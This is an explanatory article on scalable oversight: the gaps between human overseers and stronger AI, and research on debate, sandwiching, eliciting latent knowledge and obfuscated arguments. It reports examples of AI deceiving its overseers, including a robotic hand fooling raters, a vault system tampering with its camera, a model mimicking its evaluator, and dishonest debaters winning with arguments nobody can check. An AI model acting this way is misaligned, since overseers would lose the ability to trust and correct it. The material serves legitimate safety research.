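# Which Capability Gap Will Overseers of Superhuman AI Face?

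## What separates an overseer from a more capable AI system?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that seeks supervision methods that still work when an AI system is more capable than its supervisor. The supervisor, or overseer, is the person or weaker AI system that judges the stronger system's work. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, already depend on such judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce more of what those people prefer. If the raters cannot tell good work from bad, training rewards whatever looks good to them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a robotic hand trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who saw only flat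 images of the scene. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, because they could not tell this from reaching for it.

The term "scalable oversight" has had more than one meaning. An early use appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where the user of an office-cleaning robot could judge its work very well by inspecting it closely for a few hours, but doesn't have time to do so for every training example. Training therefore has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires, which makes the shortage one of ability rather than time. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the problem to both the cost of frequent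 human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate.

An overseer faces a capability gap when they can't tell good work from bad because they lack something the stronger system has. That may be a fact, the ability to follow an argument, or a trained eye. A shortage of time is a fourth gap.

### The four gaps in one hospital

In a hypothetical case, an AI system maintains the software a hospital uses to calculate and schedule drug doses. The system submits a change to the software, and a human overseer must approve it or send it back.

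Suppose the change removes an alert that appeared when a doctor prescribed clarithromycin, an antibiotic, to a patient already taking simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Together, the two drugs can cause severe muscle damage. An overseer who does not know this sees only the removal of a message that staff found annoying. This is a knowledge gap, meaning the overseer lacks facts that would settle whether the change is safe.

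The software must also handle an unreliable network, on which a nurse's tablet may send the same order several times. The AI system therefore attaches a sixty-page proof that the new code never gives a dose twice. Each step uses only rules that the overseer knows, but by page twenty the overseer has lost track of which assumptions still apply and would miss an error on page forty-one. This is a reasoning gap, in which the overseer has all the facts but cannot follow or check the chain of inference in a single piece of work.

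An experienced pharmacist might look at the same change and feel uneasy about its new confirmation screen before being able to say why. Years on hospital wards have taught the pharmacist which screens tired staff read and which they dismiss. Such skill, which experts gain from practice and cannot fully put into words, is called tacit knowledge, and an overseer without it has a judgment gap. The boundary between the judgment gap and the knowledge gap can shift. Once the pharmacist has worked out what is wrong with the screen and written it down, anyone can look up that hazard, but spotting hazards that nobody has listed still takes tacit knowledge.

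Finally, the overseer may receive 400 such changes a day. If a careful check takes twenty minutes, the day's changes need about 133 hours of work, or seventeen full-time reviewers. This is a volume gap, where the overseer could check any one piece of work but lacks the time or colleagues to check enough of them. The figure of 400 is invented, but the situation is already familiar at AI companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

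*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that the volume gap would remain even if overseers could determine whether any given action is acceptable, because checking every action of a very powerful system would cost too much, and a rare harmful action could go unchecked. One response is to hand most of the checking to a cheaper AI judge. That judge will usually be weaker than the system it checks, so it may well have the other three gaps itself.

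### Telling the gaps apart

An overseer who approves a bad change may not know which gap caused the mistake. One way to find out is to ask which single form of help would have led to the right decision.

| Gap | What would close it | Why other help falls short in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A reference sheet | More hours with the code would not reveal what the two drugs do to muscle. |
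| Reasoning | More time on the one case | The proof relies on no fact that the overseer lacks. |
| Judgment | Years of practice with feedback | No sheet lists the hazard, and a free afternoon is no substitute for years on wards. |
| Volume | More reviewers | Each reviewer can already judge any one change correctly. |

The test has to give the overseer one form of help at a time. An overseer with both a free week and a medical library could look up the drug interaction, and the extra time would appear to have closed a knowledge gap. Testing the effect of time means giving the overseer the week without the library. More reviewers can also help with a long proof, but only if it can be divided into parts that people can check separately, whereas the 400 changes are already separate.

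*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also sorts failures by what would fix them. It distinguishes raters who lack time, attention or care from raters who cannot see all the relevant information, and treats both problems as tractable. It treats the problem as fundamental when people judge a task badly even with perfect information and extended time. Its evidence includes an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries of written passages still missed more than half of the critical errors. That result suggests that more time was the wrong remedy, but the raters may not have used the time they had. The paper notes that raters who are paid per example have a reason to cut corners. Sorting failures by remedy works only if the overseer actually uses the help.

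One task can have several gaps at once. The same hospital change might delete the alert, include the sixty-page proof and arrive alongside 399 others. A reference sheet would help the overseer catch the deleted alert but not a mistake in the proof. One gap can also produce another. A reviewer with three minutes per change will not look up the interaction even if the sheet is on the desk, and so behaves like a reviewer who has no sheet. This reviewer seems to lack knowledge, but hiring more reviewers would fix the problem by giving each one more time per change.

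### Sandwiching

Testing a method of closing these gaps requires knowing what the overseer should have decided. While experts can still check a system's work, developers can simply ask them, and special oversight methods are, as Bowman and colleagues put it, "often both unnecessary and cumbersome". Once a system exceeds every expert, the methods become necessary, but no expert can check the results. Some tasks avoid this problem because a mechanical check or a later outcome settles them. A game of Go, for example, has a winner even if nobody understood the moves. Advice, research and most professional work are harder to judge this way.

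In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to rehearse overseeing superhuman AI with present models, and a year later Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a formal design. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group, the non-experts, understand the task and try honestly, but they lack some skill or knowledge they need to do the task reliably or supervise a model that does it. The model has most or all of what the task requires but does not dependably apply it, so it performs well below the experts when simply asked to do the task. The experts have everything they need to judge the work.

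The non-experts try to get the model to do the task reliably without any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with medical advice, an example they take from Cotra. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any single clinician, along with a great deal of debunked research and uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training would try to get it to give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. They might ask the same question in many different ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with consistent reasons, though this isn't guaranteed to work. The ban on expert help rules out a reference sheet, the easiest remedy for a knowledge gap. The non-experts must instead get their facts from a source they cannot fully trust, as future overseers might have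 to where no human knows the answer.

A full programme of such experiments has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, non-experts repeatedly prompt or train the model and look at the results until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts then examine the model, comparing it with one they have carefully supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' findings to improve the oversight method, then run the inner loop again. They finish by judging whether any method of that type can succeed at the task and, if none can, how often it fails and how much harm the failures are likely to do. The aim is a method dependable enough for non-experts to complete the inner loop correctly "on the first attempt", across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. Overseers of a system that exceeds every expert will need such a method because no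 expert will be able to check their results in an outer loop.

Cotra's proposal listed three pairs of non-experts and experts. In one, people who cannot program try to match the results that expert software engineers get when they train a model to write short functions that solve puzzles. A manual could teach the non-programmers what each command means, but they would still struggle to trace what a function does when it runs, so the pair combines a knowledge gap with a reasoning gap. In another, people who know very little about economics or physics are compared with specialists in training a model to answer long questions in the field. Facts probably account for much of that difference, though a good long answer in economics also takes a sense of which considerations matter, which is closer to judgment. The third pair concerns translation between English and French. The experts are fluent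 in both languages, and the non-experts are fluent in one and barely know the other, or have only a dictionary for it. (The later ban on written expert material would seem to rule the dictionary out.) A dictionary supplies facts about words, but deciding whether a sentence sounds natural to a French reader is mostly a matter of judgment. The list does not include the volume gap, because the two groups in each pair have the same amount of work to check.

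For their own first experiment, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of the experts. One task used exam questions, many on specialised subjects. The other gave participants five minutes to answer questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. People working with the model did better than either the model or people alone. The story task shows how hard it can be to say which gap an overseer faces. Participants lacked facts about the story because they had no time to read it, so a good summary or another half-hour would have served equally well.

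In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied sandwiching to people who ask an AI system to build them a website. They attribute the user's difficulty to a mixture of limited time, limited mental effort and missing expertise. Their method breaks the project into small decisions and asks the user simple questions about each, which the user may answer with "don't know" or "don't care". The model then writes a requirements document, and an evaluator counts how many of the user's real requirements it meets. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, the document met 55% of them, compared with 36% after ordinary conversation. Language models played both the user and the evaluator in the main test, although the researchers checked the simulated users against real ones. The figures are therefore better evidence for the questioning method than for any particular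 gap in human overseers.

### Debate and consultancy

Sandwiching tests oversight methods but does not supply one. The method researchers have tested most often with a weaker overseer, called the judge, is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and the judge decides between them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that in every equilibrium of this game, where neither debater could gain by changing strategy alone, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In a typical recent version, two copies of one model each argued for three turns of at most 100 words (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*).

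The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge questions a single capable adviser and then decides. Researchers usually assign the adviser the right or the wrong answer with equal probability, which Kenton and colleagues intended as a worst case of RLHF, where human raters cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They concede that this makes consultancy easy to beat, since a judge who trusts the adviser will be wrong half the time. They also tested judges who answered without help. To see how much training with such a protocol would amplify the adviser's existing mistakes, they added open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Consultancy is the more familiar arrangement outside the laboratory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation with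 the same structure.

Debate is not yet established in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it among the main approaches to scalable oversight but warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

How much debate could help the hospital overseer depends on the gap. It would help little with 400 changes a day, because a human judge would have to read 400 debates. An opposing system could call the confirmation screen's design dangerous, but the overseer would still need some feel for how a ward works to decide whether the complaint was serious. A debater could point the overseer to page 41 of the proof, which helps if the overseer can check that page without working through the previous 40. The deleted alert is the easiest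 case, because the opposing system only needs to name the two drugs and quote a source that the overseer can verify.

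## Will overseers mainly lack facts?

The simplest reason to expect a knowledge gap is that a language model's training data hold more medicine, law, chemistry and software documentation than anyone could read in a lifetime. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that models can already draw on far more information than any person who might supervise them. They expect subtle mistakes and selective use of evidence to become harder to spot as people give models harder questions. On this view, the future overseer resembles a juror in a patent case, who can follow the evidence but depends on expert witnesses to supply it.

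An overseer lacks nearly everything a model has absorbed, but most of it is irrelevant to the decision at hand. We therefore cannot tell from the amount of text alone whether overseers will mainly lack facts. A missing fact does harm when the decision depends on it and the overseer cannot get it from a trustworthy source.

Missing facts therefore fall into three kinds, according to how an overseer could obtain them. Some, such as the interaction between clarithromycin and simvastatin in the hospital example, would turn up in a search if the overseer thought to look. Others are in a source that the overseer cannot read, perhaps because it is too long or confidential, but a debater can quote the relevant lines and the overseer can confirm that the quotation is genuine. The model has worked out the rest, and nobody has observed them or written them down. Experiments on debate began with the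 second kind.

### Facts a debater can quote

Michael and colleagues deliberately created a knowledge gap between judges and debaters. Each judge got a hard question about a science fiction story from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, with one right and one wrong answer but no story. Two debaters who had read the story then argued for opposite answers. General knowledge helped little because the stories were fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge began with 45% to 55% confidence in each answer. The same 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both judges and debaters, so the two roles differed in what people had read but hardly at all in ability.

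A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations that matched the story word for word, so the judge knew they were genuine. Debaters could make up anything else. A debater could still quote a misleading sentence, but the opponent could reply by quoting the sentence after it.

With enough rounds, the debaters could have revealed the whole story and closed the gap. The researchers discouraged this by scoring the judge as log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally assigned to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. If a judge had assigned 80% probability to the right answer, another round would have to raise that to about 83% to keep the score from falling. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

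Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Because some questions were flawed, the researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%. Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, but there was no opponent to supply the passages they left out. Judges had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, and the honest debater had left out important evidence in 46% of the debates they got wrong. Judges also overlooked clear arguments, but they made many of their mistakes without having seen the decisive evidence.

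Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier material. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

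Michael and colleagues warn that they tested only a "limited notion of expertise gap", because the debaters' only advantage was access to a text. They could not say how the result would apply to larger knowledge gaps or to differences in reasoning and persuasion. They also did not test judges who start with strong opinions, a difficulty that Recchia and colleagues (2025) address in *Confirmation bias*.

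A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used the same dataset with stronger AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo drafted each argument sixteen times, and a second model chose the most persuasive draft. This time debate beat consultancy with AI debaters too, whether the judges were people or language models.

| Debaters and judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge without help |
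|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (2023) | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| GPT-4 debaters, human judges (2023) | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, AI judges (2024) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

(The 2023 figures for judges without help reflect their confidence before the debate, since the researchers did not run a separate test.)

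To measure how much the verified quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge the debates with quotations alone, with arguments alone, and with both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was much higher with quotations alone than with both, so the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side. The debates seem to have been useful because the debaters found the right lines in a long document and each checked what the other had left out.

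This fits the limits that Khan and colleagues set on their own result. Without a way to verify evidence, they write, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was correct, and a judge who had not read the story could not find out. They expect useful debates to rest on evidence such as trusted documents, simulations or experimental data. It is still unknown whether this works when the evidence is a whole scientific literature rather than a single story.

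Kenton and colleagues then compared tasks in which only the debaters saw an article, which they could quote, with tasks in which the debaters and judge saw the same material. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. The tasks with shared material covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and graduate-level science. All the judges were language models, most of them weaker than the debater.

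When an article was hidden from the judge, debate made every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than answering alone, though giving the judge the article helped more. When nothing was hidden, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 gained a little, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and Gemma 7B did worse than when it answered alone. Better debaters raised accuracy when an article was hidden but had little effect otherwise, perhaps because the judge could rely on its own view of the question.

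When Kenton and colleagues let the stronger model pick its own side, it chose the right answer for 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the text questions without one. A judge who heard only this model was about as likely to be convinced by a wrong choice as by a right one. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones. An overseer who lacks the facts may therefore do well with a single adviser most of the time but have little protection when the adviser is wrong.

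The models in these three studies, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to what debate could do with current systems. The contrast between tasks with and without a hidden text may hold up better, and it has at least two possible explanations. Debate may help mainly by giving the judge facts, in which case it has little to offer a judge who already has them. Or the AI judges may have been bad at judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers' usual training methods prepare models better for answering questions directly than for weighing two opposing arguments.

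### Facts a search would find

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published an experiment that can help separate those explanations because it used human judges and no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false in each pair, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The topics included exascale computing, 3D-printed organs and mirror molecules, which are mirror images of the molecules found in living things.

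One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research, then lost interest after concluding that such flights were not viable. Each participant chose the statement that seemed correct and rated their confidence, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers recruited participants online and gave each person only one debate or consultancy, so that nobody could apply lessons from one to the next.

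The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). Accuracy did not improve with consultancy, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve, so the sixteen-point rise probably overstates the advantage of debate. The debate group finished about nine points ahead of the consultancy group.

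Another condition tested whether people had learned something about the topic as a whole. Participants read a debate on one aspect of a topic and then answered a question about a different aspect. For example, someone who had read about the policy on supersonic flights might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4% after the debate, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

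In the other two conditions, participants discussed the debate afterward. Talking in small groups of people for three to ten minutes left their accuracy almost unchanged (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Participants who discussed the debate with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, also too small a change to mean much. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, when the researchers combined individual answers into group votes and gave more weight to confident voters. Confidence was a useful signal in general, since judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time.

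Carro and colleagues chose questions that are simple in structure but unfamiliar in content, so that each had a definite answer and people could form an opinion without already knowing it. Roughly half of the participants started with the right general belief and half with the wrong one. If the problems had required many steps of reasoning, nearly everyone might have got them wrong from the start. The even split let the researchers count both the people whom a debate corrected and those whom it misled, and debate corrected far more. Both counts matter because the case for debate depends on the assumption that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. People's opinions about unfamiliar subjects are also weak, whereas earlier work had used topics such as COVID-19, on which many participants had made up their minds.

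The researchers acknowledge that this choice has drawbacks. Their results may not extend to complex tasks, where oversight matters most, and no specialists checked the statements. The choice also made the missing facts easy to find. The true statements came from public sources such as NASA, so an overseer with a search engine could probably have settled most of the questions within minutes. Participants were still wrong 42% of the time after reading a debate.

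That is far below the 88% that human judges reached in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different questions and people, but the lack of a source text probably explains part of the gap. Carro and colleagues point out that a debater defending the false statement has to construct evidence for it. Judges in the story debates could trust at least the highlighted lines, whereas the debaters here had no shared text to quote. A participant who knew nothing about supersonic aircraft had to decide between two confident accounts of the 1970s.

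Most of the AI judges in the same study already had the facts. Before any debate, the AI judges answered about 80% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 48% for people. Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed little. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

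In other trials the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic, to imitate people with prior opinions. After a debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4's barely changed overall. Copies of Claude with a false belief became less accurate, falling from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers also told the judges to give up the belief if they met good enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions. Larger panels of AI judges did not reliably help. Panels of copies of one model tended to drift towards the majority view, and discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven different judges drawn from several models.

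Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. This would explain why people gained more than most of the AI judges, and it is consistent with the contrast that Kenton and colleagues found. Another possible explanation they offer is that debate works best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge and fails when the difference is very small or very large. We cannot tell from this study which explanation is right, because people and language models differ in much more than what they know.

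Overseers do lack facts of this kind, but they have better remedies than debate. The main difficulty is knowing what to look up, as with the hospital's deleted alert, and a hint from an opposing system may be enough to solve that.

### Facts only the model holds

Search and quotation both depend on somebody having recorded the fact. Khan and colleagues note that stronger models may have "parametric knowledge", which is stored in the numerical values that training produces and may have no source to cite. Michael and colleagues are similarly concerned that a model may be unable to briefly state the patterns it learns from a vast number of examples, even if it tries.

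Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and illustrated it with an imaginary vault. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means training a model to report what it has inferred about the world, including things its developers cannot observe. In the example, an AI system called the SmartVault protects a diamond by controlling a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly, then carries them out.

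Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow, so people must judge them by the footage. Suppose one plan ends with the diamond gone and the camera altered so that it still shows a diamond on its pedestal. The predicted footage looks perfect, and people approve the plan. Yet the predictor could hardly have forecast that footage correctly without accounting for the altered camera. In this sense, the predictor already contains the information that the diamond is gone. Anyone could understand this missing fact from one sentence, and the owners would reject the plan at once if they learned it.

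An overseer cannot find this fact by searching, because nobody has written about what will happen to this diamond. Quotations would not help either, because people can check only the footage, and it shows a diamond. If two debaters disagreed about the camera, only the one defending it would have anything to quote, and the quotation would be accurate. The judge would be like someone judging the story debates without verified quotations.

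The owners could install more cameras, including some that watch the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it. The owners would be adding equipment to protect the diamond from their own security system, and a capable enough system might find a plan that deceives every sensor.

A more direct remedy is to train the model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply the right answers in easy cases, for example when a weak system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The part of the model that answers questions, called the reporter, is then meant to keep answering correctly in harder cases. But two different reporters would give the same answers in training. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, puts the predictor's picture of events into human terms. The other, the human simulator,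 answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. If the diamond is stolen in a way that fools people, the direct translator reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Training on easy cases does not favour the direct translator. If the people who label the examples make mistakes, it favours the human simulator, which scores better by reproducing those mistakes.

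Christiano and colleagues also considered whether AI assistants could use debate or related methods to teach people enough to catch the tampering themselves. Even assuming these methods work as well as anyone could hope, they found a way the approach could fail. Training might give the predictor its understanding with much less computation than an assistant would need to discover the same things and explain them. For instance, a model that predicts how proteins fold might take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. In the vault, the system might exploit an effect in transistors that corrupts computer memory under conditions that look harmless to people, and assistants with similar computing resources might never find it.

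This is an argument about the worst case. The paper rejects a method on the basis of one plausible situation in which it fails, whether or not real systems are likely to end up there. It does not present the problem as insoluble, and it expresses hope for significant progress by the end of 2022.

A mathematical treatment followed in 2026. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a fact as latent for someone who does not observe it directly when making a decision. Developers cannot reward a model according to a fact that is latent for them, because they have nothing to compare its answer with. Friedl and colleagues then separate truth from honesty. An answer y to a question about Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if no other value is more probable given what the model believes and observes:

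Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ,

where Pr stands for the model's own probabilities. A model with poor information can be honest and wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments a capable enough model with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, which makes rewarding true answers look like a promising way to train honesty.

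Their next results limit that hope. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every model that performs optimally will learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of giving its own best guess. This can happen even when the training feedback is perfect. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every piece of code in training as correct or faulty, but would miss certain subtle faults elsewhere. A model could learn either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. Both would earn full marks, so training that selects only for performance may produce either one.

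The theorem shows only that such training cannot guarantee an honest model, not that it will produce a dishonest one. It covers methods based solely on a model's behaviour, so it does not rule out a solution from interpretability research, in which researchers try to read a model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues had treated a possible mismatch as a separate difficulty, since the most accurate model of the vault might contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "the diamond".

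Facts can leave this category when people find a way to observe them. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. But better instruments do not always help. In another of their examples, a drone sends its operator all the laser measurements it uses to navigate, but the operator cannot tell what objects are out there because a person cannot interpret the raw measurements. An overseer can thus have the evidence for a fact and still not know it, and in such cases a knowledge gap begins to resemble a gap in reasoning or judgment.

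The debate experiments barely test facts of this kind, because researchers score judges against answers that somebody has already written down. Researchers can study such facts by planting hidden knowledge in models. They can then check the answer, while the overseer has no source to consult. Friedl and colleagues recommend more work of this sort, along with tests of whether honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones.

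## Will overseers be defeated by long chains of reasoning?

Any single page of the hospital's sixty-page proof would give the overseer little trouble, but the conclusion depends on all sixty pages at once.

### How readable steps add up to an uncheckable argument

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be right for the conclusion to follow, and each step has a 99.9% chance of being right. If errors in different steps are independent, the probability that every step is right is

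0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The argument is more likely than not to contain a mistake, even though each step looks nearly certain. For the overseer to be 99% confident in the whole argument, each step would need to be about 99.999% reliable.

Spot checks do little to help when a single error can overturn the conclusion. If exactly one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, an overseer who reads 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it, and would have to read 950 to have a 95% chance. The odds are much better if the conclusion can be false only when at least 100 steps are bad. In that case, if the conclusion is false, a random sample of 50 steps will include a bad one more than 99% of the time. An argument's fragility therefore matters as much as its length. A medical claim that rests on forty separate trials may survive the loss of several, whereas a proof fails if one step is bad.

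Debate offers a faster way to find the mistake. In a 1,000-step argument, the debater defending it states what has been established by step 500, and the critic says whether the mistake comes before or after that point. They repeat this with the half the critic chose. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten rounds narrow the argument to one step, which the judge checks.

The halving also works on arguments that nobody could write down. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps is too long for any computer to run, yet 100 rounds would reduce a dispute about it to a single step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) showed in *AI safety via debate* that, with optimal play, debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, even if the judge has time only for much simpler problems. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of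 the problem's size. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that it is tempting to conclude from this that a person could supervise models that solve such problems.

That conclusion depends on the debaters having unlimited computing power, so that they always know which half contains the mistake. A critic who has to guess will choose the correct half ten times in a row in only one debate out of 1,024, which is no better than picking one of the 1,024 steps at random.

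### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they had run with human debaters and judges. They had fixed several problems with the rules, such as letting debaters give evasive answers or change what they meant by an ambiguous word. But a dishonest debater could still often build an argument that both debaters knew led to a false conclusion, although neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

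Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater applies a test that can recognise such numbers without finding their factors, and supplies a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
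2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

Together these claims imply that the number has no factors. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but, if X is well chosen, cannot say which without doing much of the work of factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that a step in the honest proof must be wrong without saying which.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause problems in a real debate, because a judge might learn that testing a number is far easier than factoring it and so find the second argument suspicious. They therefore gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that nobody in the debate can settle and that seems about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly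 one of the two assertions is false, but only someone who could settle A would know which. The debater can defend each assertion by splitting it in the same way, using a new statement that nobody can settle.

After ten rounds of splitting, the argument consists of 1,024 statements, and exactly one is false. Any given statement is 99.9% likely to be true, like the steps in the earlier example, but here the conclusion is certainly wrong. If the debaters search by halving, the honest one must guess at every split. If it guesses wrong once, every statement in the half it chose is true, and the judge will probably side with the dishonest debater.

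The judge cannot simply reject arguments of this kind, because an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step being right. A debater opposing an honest argument can claim that it has a hidden flaw, just as an honest critic of a flawed argument would. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, two debaters who disagree about how likely it is to contain a flaw, and a step that looks fine when examined.

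Barnes and Christiano's experiments used physics problems about things like icebergs and a ball on a string. Their judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the real problems would be hard for them. As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. The honest arguments were unwieldy too. Two had grown to around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument worked out. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

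The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments, so we can't tell from the experiments how often an obfuscated argument would defeat a capable critic who was new to it. One reader suggested holding a second debate about whether the argument was suspicious. That may fail if the critic is suspicious because they have seen many similar problems, since debate is poorly suited to knowledge that comes from recognizing patterns rather than reasoning in steps.

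Another reader proposed that each debater write out a full argument at the start, so that the critic could quote any sentence that lacked support. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down. This reduces the guarantee from PSPACE to MA, a complexity class that theorists believe is much smaller. MA contains the problems for which a checker with limited time, who may make random choices, can verify a complete proof of manageable length. Debate would still help with arguments too long for a person to check unaided, but not with the astronomically long ones that the original theorem covered.

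### What later debate theorems assume and prove

Much of the later theory concerns what a debater with limited computing power can achieve. In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, which limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. The debaters argue about the result of a fixed procedure, some of whose steps call for human judgment. One debater writes out the steps, the other challenges one as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more.

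This avoids obfuscated arguments because the honest debater can carry out the whole procedure and compare every step. With 1,000 steps, the critic does 1,000 steps of work and the judge does one. The protocol therefore assumes that the reasoning can be broken into steps a person could judge, and that there are few enough steps for a model to work through. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may fail because a model might reach an answer in a short computation of its own, while the version that people can judge is too long for the model to produce. The debaters could then explore only part of the long version, and obfuscated arguments would be a problem again.

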